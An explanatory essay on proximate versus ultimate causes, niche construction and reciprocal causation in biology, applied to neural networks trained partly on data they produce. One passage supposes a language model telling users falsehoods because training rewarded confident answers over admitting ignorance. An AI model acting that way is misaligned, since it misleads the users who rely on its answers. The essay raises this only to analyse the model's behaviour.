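# Reciprocal causation and niche construction in networks trained on their own data

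## How-questions and why-questions about an organism and about a trained network

In evolutionary biology, reciprocal causation means that A causes B and B later causes A. Niche construction is one source of it. Organisms change their surroundings, which alters the natural selection that acts on them or their descendants. Something similar can happen when an artificial neural network, a program that gets its abilities by adjusting a very large set of numbers in response to examples, is trained partly on examples it produced itself. Understanding what is unusual about this case requires an older distinction between asking how a trait works and asking why it exists.

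### Mayr's warbler

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr gave the distinction between how-questions and why-questions its standard form in a 1961 article in *Science*. He asked why a warbler at a summer place in New Hampshire had started its migration on the night of 25 August, and offered four equally legitimate causes, which Konner (2021) relays in *Nine Levels of Explanation*. The bird would starve if it tried to winter there. It had evolved genes that make a warbler migrate in response to certain stimuli. Its physiology tracks day length, and the days were getting shorter. Northerly winds had also brought cold air that day.

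The shortening days and the cold air are what Mayr called proximate causes. Proximate causes make a trait or behaviour occur now, and include both the mechanisms inside the animal and whatever triggers them. Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, give the example of day length affecting the concentration of a hormone in a bird's brain. The danger of starving and the evolved genes are ultimate causes. They are part of the history, usually of selection, that explains why the trait exists. In this case, warblers that left before winter had more surviving young than warblers that stayed.

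Mayr held that the two kinds of answer complete each other. A physiologist who measures hormones does not refute an ecologist who counts insects in January, and Mayr thought that many heated arguments in biology came from people missing this. Bergman and Beehner give a simpler example in *Leveling with Tinbergen*. Chimpanzees eat fruit both because the sweet taste is rewarding and because fruit supplies energy for survival.

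Biologists have used the word "ultimate" in two senses. In a passage quoted in The Philosophers' Magazine's *The Proximate–Ultimate Distinction and Evolutionary Developmental biology*, Mayr described ultimate causes as "causes that have a history", built into the organism over thousands of generations of natural selection. Many of Mayr's followers nevertheless took "ultimate" to mean a trait's function, or what it is good for. According to the *Review of From Darwin to Derrida by David Haig*, the biologist David Haig argues that people have treated two separate contrasts as one: immediate against historical causes, and mechanism against adaptive function. What a trait is good for can differ from why it evolved. In an example Konner reports from this literature, noses hold up eyeglasses but did not evolve for that reason.

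Mayr's defenders still disagree about which sense of "why" is right. The historical sense has the practical advantage of not requiring a purpose. On the reading in *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, Mayr's warbler needs no goal, not even reproduction, and the full answer to the "why" is that its ancestors behaved this way and bred successfully. The same restraint is useful with a neural network, because it is easy to talk about what the system "wants", and such talk often goes beyond the evidence.

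### Tinbergen's four questions

Two years after Mayr's article, Niko Tinbergen, a founder of ethology (the biological study of behaviour), proposed a finer division into four questions about any behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops within a lifetime, what function it serves, and how it evolved.

Konner answers all four questions for a white-crowned sparrow that has just sung. The mechanism is a set of song circuits in the forebrain that surges of sex hormone had enlarged, and that responded when the bird heard other males singing nearby. As for development, the sparrow heard its father's dialect early in life and practised it in adolescence. The function of singing is to raise reproductive success. In the history of the lineage, the sparrow's ancestors already had mating songs that evolution could modify.

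Tinbergen used an experiment to show that questions about function can be answered with evidence rather than made-up stories. Black-headed gulls carry empty eggshells away from the nest. Tinbergen's group scattered gulls' eggs widely where carrion crows and herring gulls hunted, and the predators found eggs more readily when an empty shell lay four inches away. So removing shells protects the brood. The experiment shows what the behaviour does now but leaves open how it began, which could have been, for example, as a way of gathering nest material.

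Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen’s four questions*, gives the standard two-by-two table for fitting the four questions to Mayr's two. Mechanism and development are classed as proximate, and function and evolutionary history as evolutionary, the word Mayr later recommended in place of "ultimate". The fit is looser than the table implies. Konner notes that Mayr's "genetic cause" of the warbler's departure has elements of two of Tinbergen's questions, since the genes are a product of evolution and also guide development. Bergman and Beehner argue that Tinbergen never established how the four questions relate to one another, and that "ultimate causation" confuses past causes with past consequences.

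Bergman and Beehner use the example of a stack of sieves that sorts stones by size. There are two ways to explain why a stone in one of the sorted piles is as big as it is. One describes the breakage and erosion that shaped the stone. The other describes the holes in the mesh, which explain why a stone of that size ended up in that pile, though the mesh never shaped any stone. Bergman and Beehner compare natural selection to the mesh, because it sorts variants by their consequences, while mutation and recombination produce the variants. They would therefore group mechanism, development and evolutionary history together as causes, and treat function separately as a matter of consequences. Whether or not one adopts their scheme, the statement "training caused this behaviour" may also combine two claims.

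### What training is

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its input is numbers that represent the pixels of an image or the tokens (words and pieces of words) of a text. The network multiplies these by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes them through simple functions, and repeats this over many layers to produce its output numbers. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions of weights and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

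Training sets a network's weights using a loss, a number that measures how far the output falls short of what it should have been. Suppose a language model reads "The capital of Peru is" and the text continues with "Lima". If the model gave "Lima" a probability of 0.2, the loss is commonly calculated as −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If the probability were 0.25, the loss would be about 1.39.

A gradient step changes the weights so as to bring the loss down. The gradient records, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly, and the step moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

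θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, a small number that the engineers choose. A toy network with a single weight w, whose output is w times its input, shows the procedure. If w = 1, the input is 2 and the desired output is 6, then the output is 2 and the loss, measured as squared error, is 16. The gradient is −16, so increasing w lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.05, w rises to 1.8, the output becomes 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. Further steps move w towards 3. Training a large model follows the same procedure, but updates billions of weights at once and averages the gradient over a batch of examples.

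The data distribution determines which examples appear in training and how often. In the first and longest phase of training a language model, it is usually a huge collection of text that engineers have gathered and filtered. The distribution matters as much as the loss does. With the same loss formula, a model that sees mostly French text will end up better at French than one that sees little of it.

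Many tasks have no correct output for a network to copy. For these, engineers use reinforcement learning, in which the network acts and receives a score called the reward. In this setting the network is called a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible action or answer a probability. A rollout is the record of one complete attempt, such as a game played to the end or a solution to a mathematics problem written out token by token. A program, a person or another network scores the rollout, and the gradient step then makes high-scoring rollouts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. If the policy tries a problem four times and gets it right once, the step makes what it did on that attempt more probable, even though nobody has shown it a solution.

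The data, what the outputs are compared with, and the loss or reward together make up the training signal, which is everything that determines how the weights change.

### Carrying the pair over

A trained network is inanimate, yet it has certain behaviours because some process in its past favoured them over others. This makes it an exception to a rule stated by Mayr, who did not expect the distinction between how-questions and why-questions to be useful for machines. In a recording published by Web of Stories, he says that inanimate matter has only one set of causes while living things always have both, and he calls this difference absolute.

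The same distinction can be applied to a language model that tells a user something false. The proximate cause is whatever inside the network produced the sentence. Mechanistic interpretability looks for causes of this kind. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) describe the field as treating a network as a set of features (internal representations that a person can make sense of) connected by the weights into circuits. They would ask which circuits carry out deception and whether the model represents the truth in one place or throughout the network. The ultimate cause is the training history that favoured such sentences. For example, confident answers may have earned more reward than admissions of ignorance. As with the warbler, the two explanations are compatible, and knowing what was rewarded does not tell us which circuit produced the sentence.

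*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), the best-known attempt to apply biologists' questions to machines, divides those questions differently. It proposed that scientists study algorithms much as ethologists study animals, and it adapted Tinbergen's questions to machines. Mechanism is what triggers and generates a behaviour, such as how a poker program represents the state of the game. Development is how the machine acquired the behaviour, whether from engineers' design choices, human-labelled datasets or its own experience. Function concerns the consequences that make a behaviour persist, as when a trading strategy makes money and rival firms copy it. Evolution covers the longer history, including old microprocessor design decisions that still constrain new software, and how one "mutation" in a driverless car can reach millions of others through a software update.

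This scheme treats training as development, which makes it a proximate cause, and treats incentives and market forces as the ultimate causes. It contradicts the translation above because the two differ on what counts as the individual. If the individual is the whole network, then training is its youth, like the sparrow's months of practice, and selection happens when companies keep some systems and drop others. If the individuals are rival ways of answering within a single network, then selection happens during training, which favours some over others. The second view is more helpful for explaining a trait that appeared halfway through a particular run, because the training signal changed the weights during that week while the market probably stayed the same.

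The word "selection" is partly misleading here. Bergman and Beehner mention in passing that some filters, such as a potato ricer, reshape what goes through them, and say that natural selection does not. A gradient step is like the ricer, because it alters a single network rather than picking the best of many finished ones. Reinforcement learning is closer to sorting, because the rollouts differ and receive different rewards, but it too ends by changing the weights. If anything, this strengthens the historical answer, because training produced the network's weights, while a sieve only sorts stones that already have their sizes.

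### A selector that stands outside

Mayr's account of warbler migration and the textbook picture of training both assume that causation runs one way. The seasons shape migration, but migration does not affect the seasons. Laland and colleagues remark that one can explain why warblers fly south without explaining how the seasons depend on the tilt of the Earth's axis. On this assumption, as *More on how and why* (Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues, 2012) describes it, causation starts in the environment and ends in a changed organism, so the selective environment itself needs no explanation.

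A fixed dataset affects a network as the seasons affect an organism, without being affected in return. Let D be the data distribution and L(θ) the average error of the network with weights θ over examples drawn from D. Changing θ changes the errors but not D. An encyclopaedia article from 2010 stays the same however badly the network predicts it. So if someone asks why a model prefers American spellings, it is enough to answer that most of its training text used them. How the text came to be that way is a question for another field, just as biologists leave the Earth's axial tilt to astronomers.

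Laland, Sterelny and their co-authors object to Mayr's separation of how-questions from why-questions because many organisms help to make the conditions that select among them. Rahwan and colleagues describe the equivalent in machines. Their examples are a trading program that learns odd short-term strategies from its own past actions and the market's response to them, and systems that learn from human data and then influence the data that humans later produce. In reinforcement learning the dependence is built in, since the policy being updated also generated the rollouts. When a network's data, opponents, tasks or grades come partly from the network itself, has it helped to cause its own training signal, and if so, how should we explain its resulting traits?

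## The argument that organisms help make the selection that shapes them

Biologists had put the question of self-made selection into mathematics long before anyone asked it about networks. In *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, Levins and Lewontin (1983) wrote the one-way picture of evolution as two short equations to reject it. Other biologists usually credit the equations only to Richard Lewontin, a Harvard evolutionary biologist.

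### One letter in an equation

The one-way picture looks like this:

dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(E)

O stands for the organism (more exactly, the traits of an evolving population), E for its environment and t for time. The function f gives dO/dt, the rate at which the organism changes, from the current O and E. It includes O because species respond differently to the same surroundings. A stone under a tree matters to a thrush that cracks snail shells on it, but not to the woodpecker on the trunk. The function g gives the rate at which the environment changes, and it does not include O. On this view, climate and geology follow their own laws regardless of what lives there.

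Lewontin left the equation for the organism alone and changed the other one:

dE/dt = g(O, E)

An invented example shows how much it matters whether the equation for the environment, E, includes the organism, O. Suppose E is soil moisture, from 0 (dry) to 10 (waterlogged), and O is the moisture that a burrowing animal is suited to. The animal's ancestors lived in ponds, so O starts at 10, but the soil is at 0. The animal evolves towards the soil at a tenth of the gap per unit of time, so dO/dt = 0.1(E − O). If it has no effect on the soil, its descendants end up suited to 0, whatever value O started at. Now suppose that burrowing also makes the soil wetter, with dE/dt = 0.4(O − E). Both O and E then settle at 8. If O had started at 5, they would have settled at 4. The original soil alone no longer explains where the animal ends up, so an explanation has to include what its ancestors were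 like.

Levins and Lewontin concluded that the environment and the organism can't be neatly separated into cause and effect. They describe how the sea lion evolved from a land carnivore for which water was at first a marginal habitat. A slight change that suited the animal to water made swimming a larger part of its life, which strengthened selection for limbs that swim well. The sea stayed the same but came to matter more to the animal, so "environment" here means the surroundings as they affect a particular way of life.

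Nobody has specified f and g, so the equations alone yield no predictions. Tanaka, Godfrey-Smith and Kerr (2021) call them a heuristic and build a model from them in which a population moves on two landscapes at once, each depending on both traits and environment. The equations are also easy to read as an insult to other biologists, who already used coupled equations for predators and prey. Fromhage and Houston (2022), in *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*, complain that dE/dt = g(E) misdescribes standard theory. According to *Why is niche construction contentious?*, an explainer by supporters of Lewontin's approach, Lewontin was attacking the assumption that organisms' effects on the physical world are too slight or too brief to matter to evolution. On this account, he never meant to deny that organisms change their surroundings, or to describe cases where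 the relevant environment is other organisms.

A network trained on a fixed dataset fits the first pair of equations, with its weights as O and the data distribution as E.

### Worms, dams and milk

The Oxford biologist John Odling-Smee named the activity niche construction. He later defined it, with Kevin Laland and the geneticist Marcus Feldman, as the process by which organisms modify their own or each other's niches through their metabolism, activities and choices. A niche in this sense is the sum of the selection pressures on a population. The definition is broad enough to cover moving to a new place as well as digging a burrow.

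Everything an organism does changes its surroundings a little, so the definition of niche construction needs limits. In *An introduction to niche construction theory*, Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016) require that the organism significantly modify environmental conditions and that the modification influence selection on some population. To show that niche construction has also caused evolution, a researcher must find that a population responded to the changed selection. Laland and colleagues admit that for many familiar examples, including nests and burrows, nobody has yet shown this.

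Some of these changes outlast the organisms that made them. In *Niche Construction*, Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman (1996) call it ecological inheritance when organisms pass on a changed environment, and the selection it exerts, to later generations. Web spiders inherit only genes, because each spins its own web, though the constant presence of webs may have led to further habits, such as the dummy spiders that one genus puts in its webs to distract birds. A cuckoo chick also inherits the nest its mother chose, and life in other birds' nests has apparently favoured chicks that throw out the host's eggs. Earthworms inherit an environment changed by many generations of ancestors.

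Earthworms are the standard example because they seem so poorly suited to life on land. Laland and Sterelny (2006), in *Seven Reasons (Not) to Neglect Niche Construction*, explain that worms still have the kidneys of freshwater animals and produce large amounts of urine, which ought to dry them out. They survive because their tunnels, mucus and waste change the structure of the soil, making it easier for them to draw in water and partly making up for their kidneys. Every worm also hatches into topsoil that its ancestors helped to make.

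This kind of inheritance can delay evolutionary responses. Suppose one gene affects how much soil a worm processes and another affects how much mucus its skin secretes. Selection on the mucus gene depends on the state of the soil, which takes many generations to change. If selection on soil processing stops or reverses, the mucus gene keeps changing in its old direction for some generations because the altered soil remains. Odling-Smee and colleagues call this evolutionary momentum.

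A beaver's dam creates a lake, and the lake alters selection on many other beaver traits, from social behaviour to vulnerability to disease. Families of beavers often maintain a dam for decades, which can far exceed one beaver's lifespan. Construction can also keep conditions steady. Burrows and termite mounds, for example, vary less in temperature than the air outside. Laland and colleagues point out that inherited genes tend to work well when the future resembles the past, and that organisms make this more likely by making their surroundings more predictable.

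The best evidence comes from people. Most human adults cannot digest much lactose, the sugar in milk, but many can in populations with a long history of dairy farming. Feldman and Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza modelled how the gene variant for adult digestion could have spread in the roughly 300 generations available. In their model, the variant became common only if the children of milk drinkers were very likely to drink milk themselves. A later statistical comparison of populations, by Clare Holden and Ruth Mace, concluded that dairy farming came before the gene variant. This order means that a cultural habit created the selection. Laland says in *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014) that biologists had long favoured the opposite order.

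### Seven objections

Laland and Sterelny organised their 2006 paper around seven reasons biologists had given, in print or in conversation, for ignoring niche construction. The oldest is that it is rare outside our own species, as George Gaylord Simpson and Theodosius Dobzhansky had maintained around 1950. Laland and Sterelny reply by counting the species that build. Nearly all of the about 9,500 known species of ants and 2,000 of termites build nests, as do most of the 9,000 or more species of birds. These counts show that building is common, but not how often it redirected evolution.

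Another worry is that feedback makes evolution too complicated to study. Laland and Sterelny point to mathematical models that already include feedback and give different results from models without it. In some models with feedback, an otherwise harmful gene variant spreads through the whole population. They acknowledge that their own results come from specialised models with only two genes, but models built with other methods give similar results.

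A more philosophical objection is that niche construction is a background condition rather than an evolutionary process. Population size also affects evolution, because chance matters more in small populations, yet few biologists would call it a process. Scott-Phillips and colleagues give the usual list of evolutionary processes as natural selection, genetic drift (random change in how common genes are), mutation and migration between populations.

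Laland and Sterelny answer that what counts as background depends on the question. Someone studying how rabbits evolve resistance to a virus can take it for granted that rabbits breed in warrens, but someone studying how rabbits and hares came to differ cannot, because hares do not use warrens. Another example is eucalyptus trees, which encourage fires that keep the woodland open. A biologist who wants to know how small marsupials cope with newly arrived foxes can treat the open woodland as fixed, but one studying how eucalypts evolved must also explain it.

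This is a good reply to anyone who would leave niche construction out of every model, but a weaker argument for treating it as equal to natural selection. Laland and Sterelny also argue that niche construction meets the criteria behind a list of 21 evolutionary processes that the biologist John Endler drew up in 1986. But Endler's list includes effective population size, which is very close to the example meant to illustrate a mere condition. If a process is anything that affects the rate or direction of evolution, niche construction easily qualifies, but so do many other things. For explaining a particular trait, the label matters less than whether a model that holds the organism's effect on its surroundings fixed still gives the right answer.

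The most serious objection is that natural selection causes niche construction. Beavers build dams because selection favoured genes for building dams, so whatever the dam causes is ultimately an effect of selection. Richard Dawkins defends a view of this kind. He calls a dam an extended phenotype, meaning an effect of genes outside the body that carries them, and he treats it like any other adaptation. If this account is complete, the apparent loop between organism and environment is a one-way chain of causes that starts with selection.

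One of Laland and Sterelny's two replies is that some niche construction is not produced by genes specific to it. Nobody has genes for dairy farming, and genetic differences between societies do not explain why some farm cattle and others do not. The woodpecker finch of the Galápagos learns to dig insects out of bark with a cactus spine, and it can do so without copying other finches. Selection gave the bird a general ability to learn, but that ability does not guarantee that it will learn to use a spine. Laland and Sterelny suggest that the habit then favoured a bill suited to holding tools over the sharp bill of a true woodpecker. This is a conjecture, so the finch is a weaker case than dairy farming.

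In their other reply, they grant that genes control dam building but point out that these genes spread among beavers whose surroundings earlier beavers had already altered. Selection explains the dams, but it was partly shaped by older dams, which were themselves a product of earlier selection, and so on back through the generations. Laland and Sterelny call this reciprocal causation rather than "cyclical causation" because an evolving population does not return to its starting point.

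Dawkins wrote that cyclical causation "leaves me cold" because changing a body in an experiment never produces a matching change in its genes, whereas changing genes sometimes changes bodies. He concluded that causation runs only from genes to bodies. Laland and Sterelny accept this about bodies but not about environments. If organisms alter their surroundings in the same way for long enough, the alteration will precede and correlate with changes in the population's genes. This effect on genes occurs through selection on the population, not through changes to any individual body. The argument shows that niche construction is part of the history of such traits, but not how large a part it played. Determining that requires evidence about each case, and dairy farming is one of the few cases for which some exists.

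Laland and Sterelny also answer the objection that niche construction changes nothing fundamental. They argue that it adds ecological inheritance to genetic inheritance, allows learned habits to redirect selection, and alters how the young develop. If seabirds move from open ground into burrows, for example, their eggs no longer need camouflage, and the steadier conditions also affect which genetic differences show up in the chicks. Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman had gone further in a 2003 book, writing that niche construction "requires a reformulation of evolutionary theory". Manning and Godfray (2004) called this a bold claim in their review, *Niche Markets*.

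They concede that if adaptation means that a lineage changes to fit its environment, then niche construction does not adapt the constructing lineage. It can still produce a good match between worm and soil, because the worm changes the soil.

The remaining complaint, which Dawkins also made, is that the term "niche construction" groups engineering that benefits the engineer, such as a worm lining its burrow with leaves, with mere by-products, such as a change in soil chemistry. Laland and Sterelny reply that both alter the selection on the worm. They are right about the consequences, but the two still need different explanations, because lining a burrow probably has a function, while the change in soil chemistry may have none.

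### The warbler and the peacock

In 2011 Laland and colleagues, including Sterelny, used reciprocal causation to criticise Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes. Their article in *Science* begins by asking why Mayr's example of bird migration seems so clear, and it gives four reasons:

- Migration is an evolved behaviour and an expensive one, so selection must have favoured it for some reason.
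- Birds evolved from flightless dinosaurs, so migration probably evolved from a state in which birds did not migrate.
- The seasons do not change because birds migrate.
- Researchers can understand the physiology of migration without knowing what selection favoured it, and the other way round.

In a note, Laland and his co-authors complicate the migration example by adding that animals can migrate without flying, so the ancestors of birds may already have migrated, and that some birds partly learn to migrate from others. The broad definition of niche construction is also awkward here, since it includes moving to a new place. Under that definition, a warbler that flies south is constructing its niche because it changes which winter it has to survive, even though it has no effect on the winter in New Hampshire.

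The peacock's tail is harder to fit into Mayr's scheme. It evolved because peahens preferred to mate with males with impressive tails. A peahen's preference is a proximate cause of her choice of mate, and it depends on both inherited tendencies and her experience while growing up. But together, the choices of many peahens are also the selection that acts on the tail. The preference itself evolved in response to differences between males' tails that were linked to fitness.

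Laland and his co-authors conclude from this that a developmental process belongs in the ultimate explanation of the peacock's tail. An ultimate explanation of a trait refers to the selection that favoured it. Biologists can take the source of that selection as given if it is independent of the trait, but if the two evolve together, biologists have to explain the source as well. For the tail, that means explaining how peahens acquire their preferences, which includes how they develop and what they learn. Laland and his co-authors add that this developmental process may even have started the coevolution of tail and preference, since nobody can say in general whether a new preference or a new difference between tails came first.

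The article also diagrams the argument, with arrows for causes. In the diagram of Mayr's view, a trait in one generation affects the trait in the next only by affecting how many offspring its bearers have, and so which genes they pass on. An arrow from the trait to the environment adds a second route, because the next generation develops and competes in the altered environment. Statistical methods can sometimes distinguish such diagrams without an experiment. For example, if X affects Z only through Y, then X and Z should be unrelated among cases with the same Y.

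On this account, one-way selection is a special case of reciprocal causation in which the feedback is negligible. In the soil example, if the animal's effect on moisture falls from 0.4 to 0.001, animal and soil meet at about 0.1 instead of 0, and a biologist who ignored the effect would hardly be wrong. Laland and his co-authors want biologists to expect feedback by default and treat its absence as the exception. In the longer follow-up, written without Sterelny, Laland and colleagues add that only evidence can show which causal links matter in a given case.

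Biologists already studied sexual selection as a form of feedback, but according to the follow-up article, most of these studies track genes or population numbers and leave out how individuals develop. They omit the possibility that development starts the feedback or gives it a direction. This is the article's response to the possible objection that the peacock example adds nothing new.

The argument leaves part of Mayr's distinction in place. Laland and colleagues keep the rule that answers to how-questions and answers to why-questions are not rivals, which they call "valid and valuable". They reject the further claim that ultimate explanations cannot refer to proximate processes and are concerned only with biological evolution. Many biologists have assumed that this claim follows from the rule, but it does not. The peahen's preference helps to answer two separate questions, how she chooses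 a mate and why peacocks have such tails.

### Developmental bias

Earthworms and peahens influence evolution by changing selection, but organisms can also influence it by limiting the variation that selection acts on. Their development produces some variants more readily than others, a tendency called developmental bias. This bias can affect which way a population evolves, whereas selection alone would determine the direction if random mutation produced small changes equally in every direction. Laland and colleagues report that mammals share a way of regulating tooth growth that allows teeth to vary only in certain directions, and that this largely explains how mammal teeth have evolved. Similarly, separate populations of African cichlid fish have evolved strikingly similar sets of traits, perhaps partly because they inherited the same system of development.

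Simple arithmetic shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that two new forms of a tooth would be equally useful, but form A arises nine times as often as form B. If the first form to spread stays, about 90% of lineages will end up with A. Even if B were twice as likely to spread once it had arisen, A would still win in nine out of eleven lineages, or about 82%. A biologist who looked only at how well the teeth worked would expect B to be more common.

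In Lewontin's terms, developmental bias is one reason O appears in f, the rule for how the organism changes, and niche construction is the reason O appears in g, the rule for how the environment changes. Developmental bias can therefore let an organism influence the direction of its own evolution even when it has no effect on its surroundings.

A network trained by reinforcement learning has a comparable bias. It receives rewards only for the attempts it makes, so training will rarely reinforce a method that the network almost never tries, even if that method would score highest. This can happen even when the grader doesn't change. The bias can also grow, because a rewarded attempt becomes more probable in the next round of training. The tooth example has no close parallel to this, since the spread of form A need not make A-like variants arise more often.

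## What Mayr's defenders reply, and the tests their replies set

Mayr's defenders deny that niche construction damages the distinction between proximate and ultimate causes, though few dispute that organisms change their surroundings or that this can change selection. Several made this case in 2013, in *Biology & Philosophy* commentaries on the longer version of the critique, and Laland and colleagues answered them in the same issue. Philosophers have argued about it since. The defenders' replies are useful beyond the dispute over Mayr because they show what a claim of reciprocal causation has to establish.

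### Old words and a disputed claim

One defence is that Mayr's terms already cover feedback. According to the critics' response, Thomas Dickins and Robert Barton argued that nobody can describe a case of feedback without the words "proximate" and "ultimate" or synonyms for them. On this view, even the critics' account of the peacock uses both of Mayr's categories. Dickins and Barton thought niche construction amounted to the fact that "what comes before influences what comes next".

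Laland and colleagues concede much of this. They had described the peacock in Mayr's terms themselves, and they say they never disputed that this was possible. They still prefer to speak of mechanism, function and evolutionary history, because "ultimate" conflates the last two. The defenders' own commentaries support this objection. Dickins and Barton allow an ultimate account to cover a neutral trait that spread by chance, while another defender, Andy Gardner, calls that a mistake. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, recommends abandoning the term "ultimate cause" because it is ambiguous, and the critics applaud the suggestion.

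The remaining claim is that development answers only how-questions. Dickins and Barton maintained that Mayr never denied that development could affect evolution, but the record contradicts them, at least for Mayr's later career. *The proximate–ultimate distinction and evolutionary developmental biology* (Scholl and Pigliucci 2014) quotes a 1984 passage in which Mayr dismissed two critics of evolutionary theory for expecting Darwinians to explain development. He said they had confused proximate and ultimate causes. In 1986 the geneticist Bruce Wallace wrote that embryologists need not explain how bodily development might affect the evolution of developmental programmes. So biologists did use the distinction to keep development out of evolutionary explanation, whether or not the distinction logically required this.

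### What a trait is for

Gardner (2013), in *Ultimate explanations concern the adaptive rationale for organism design*, avoids the ambiguity by choosing one meaning. A proximate explanation gives an adaptation's mechanism, and an ultimate explanation gives its rationale, or what it is for. A trait that spread by chance has no rationale and so no ultimate explanation. Gardner objects that Laland and colleagues count every process in an organism's evolutionary past as ultimate, which makes the distinction between the two kinds of explanation meaningless.

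The critics answer that a function is not a cause. A warbler reaches its winter food after it has left New Hampshire, so the food cannot have made it leave. The critics look for the cause in past selection instead. Laland and colleagues accept a mathematical argument that Gardner relies on, which holds that natural selection leads organisms to act as if they were maximising their own reproductive success and, to some extent, their relatives'. But they don't accept that everything that looks designed came from selection on genes, since learned traditions can look designed too.

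Gardner's definition is clear, and it suits a biologist who wants to know whether a trait is an adaptation. But it excludes the critics' main question. For example, knowing what a peacock's tail is for does not explain why peahens came to prefer such tails.

Gardner also worries about a "tangled mess of causation", because if every cause is also an effect, it is unclear where an explanation should stop. Laland and colleagues think this worry is overdone. Biologists who study sexual selection have always had to decide how far back to trace a cause, and they have made progress by writing equations in which two things change together. Researchers can use evidence to settle whether a given bout of sexual selection began with the male trait or the female preference.

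Some researchers explain human cooperation by social norms under which people reward cooperators and punish cheats. Gardner and two co-authors objected in 2011 that punishment, and the satisfaction people get from it, only explain how people are brought to cooperate, and not why evolution produced a mind that enjoys punishing. Mayr's critics reply that once a society punishes cheats, people inclined to cooperate do better in it, so the norm is a source of selection. They grant that the norm also needs an explanation, perhaps an older sense of fairness, but they hold that in this case cooperation would not have evolved without the norm. Gardner's question is fair, and naming a norm does not answer it, but the norm may still be part of the answer to why people cooperate.

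### The dam and the dairy

Dawkins argues that selection on beavers' genes produced the dam. In a 2004 reply, quoted in Haddad's *The Scope of Reciprocal Causation* (2024), he concluded that "the beaver dam is as much an adaptation as the beaver tail". In the same reply, he called on biologists to abandon the phrase "niche construction" immediately.

This account of why beavers build dams is hard to fault. It is less complete as an account of beaver evolution because, as Laland and Sterelny object, it considers only the benefit to the genes for dam building. The lake could also help other genes spread, such as a hypothetical gene that protects beavers against a parasite of still water.

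Some important changes to an environment do not come from adaptations. Scott-Phillips and colleagues give the example of seabirds whose droppings turn shrubby islands into grassland, though the birds did not evolve to fertilise islands. Dawkins's argument does not cover such cases, because selection need not have favoured any gene for its effect on the island.

The paper by Scott-Phillips and colleagues is unusual because four sceptics wrote it with Laland. It compares two accounts of milk digestion. The sceptics hold that dairy farming did what a change of climate might have done. It altered the surroundings so that people with a certain gene variant had more children, and the variant spread by natural selection. They argue that farming should not be called an evolutionary process, since nobody calls a change of climate one.

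Laland answers that farming differs from climate in three ways. First, people farm on the basis of what they know, so the change is not random and can produce surroundings that would never arise otherwise. Second, the amount of change depends on how much farming people do, often over many generations. Third, no gene for dairy farming had to spread beforehand. The second difference seems the strongest, because a society in which more adults can drink milk may well come to rely more on its herds, whereas the spread of milk drinking does not change the climate in the same way.

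Both sides eventually agreed that their accounts now differ more in style of explanation than in findings or predictions. The sceptics want a prediction that standard theory could not explain even afterwards, and they do not believe anyone can supply one. That is a reasonable demand to make of people who want to reform evolutionary theory, but it is too strict for someone who only wants to know why a particular population can digest milk, since dairy farming has to be part of the explanation on either account.

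### Feedback in the standard models

Erik Svensson, an evolutionary biologist, argued in 2018 that feedback is already part of standard evolutionary theory, which would weaken the critics' case for reform. Haddad considers this the fullest version of the objection and lists its main examples: selection that depends on how common a trait is, coevolution between species, and the study of how population change and genetic change affect each other.

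The idea dates back at least to Ronald Fisher's 1930 account of the sex ratio. Suppose 20 males and 80 females together produce 200 young. Each young animal has one father and one mother, so males average 10 offspring and females average 2.5. Parents therefore have four times as many grandchildren through each son as through each daughter. A tendency to produce sons spreads, and its advantage shrinks as males become more common, disappearing when the sexes are equal in number. Selection depends on the sex ratio at every step, even though the animals have not changed their physical surroundings.

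This kind of dependence can also favor the common form. Some tropical butterflies taste bad and have bright patterns that warn predators. Predators learn the pattern they meet most often, so a butterfly with a rare pattern is in more danger. Two valleys with the same predators could therefore end up with different patterns just because different ones were common at the start.

The critics don't contest any of this. Laland and colleagues quote Haig's remark that few biologists would deny that evolving organisms alter their environment and later selection, and they agree. Haig also accepted that genes, bodies and environments have a recursive relationship in which development plays an important role. The critics ask what "important" means here, and they see two possibilities. Development might only turn genes into bodies, which live or die and so change the gene pool before the cycle repeats.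 Or it might also produce useful new variants or steer selection in a particular direction. Haig told them that the first reading was closer to what he had meant.

They then make a concession that clarifies the dispute more than any of the defences do. They write that if development added no novelty and gave selection no direction, such cases "would reduce to repeated bouts of unidirectional causation". For them, a loop counts as reciprocal causation only if the organism's development adds novelty or gives selection direction.

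Svensson's examples show that feedback is not a new discovery, but they give Mayr less support. If standard models have contained feedback since 1930, then a picture in which the environment acts and the organism only responds never described standard theory well. Haddad adds that most of the examples link whole populations to their environments, which leaves open how well the theory handles what individual organisms do.

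### The arsonist and the oxygen

Scholl and Pigliucci think that both sides have been arguing about the wrong thing. When a shed burns down, the arsonist's match and the oxygen are both causes. An investigator's report mentions only the match, because every shed is surrounded by oxygen, so oxygen cannot explain why this one burned. The investigator is not denying that the oxygen was there. On their reading, Mayr left development out of his explanations in the same way. He insisted that selection acts on whole organisms rather than directly on genes, and could hardly have believed that development played no part in producing those organisms.

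Mayr's defenders object to using reciprocal causation as a test for when his scheme fails. They argue that the test covers too many cases, because every organism has some effect on its surroundings. They add that it leaves out developmental bias, which can occur without the organism affecting its environment.

One of their examples is an experiment that Pere Alberch and Emily Gale published in 1985. Salamander species differ in the bones of their feet. Alberch and Gale treated the developing limbs of a large species with colchicine, a poison that stops cells from dividing. The limb buds ended up smaller, and the feet that grew from them had almost the same skeleton as those of a smaller species. So the smaller species could have its arrangement of foot bones simply because it is small, without any selection for that arrangement, though selection may still have made the species small.

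Scholl and Pigliucci generalise from this that an explanation must include how development produced variation only when that variation is lumpy or lopsided. Similarly, they argue that an explanation should emphasise niche construction, the organism's effect on its environment, when the population would have evolved very differently if the environment had stayed the same.

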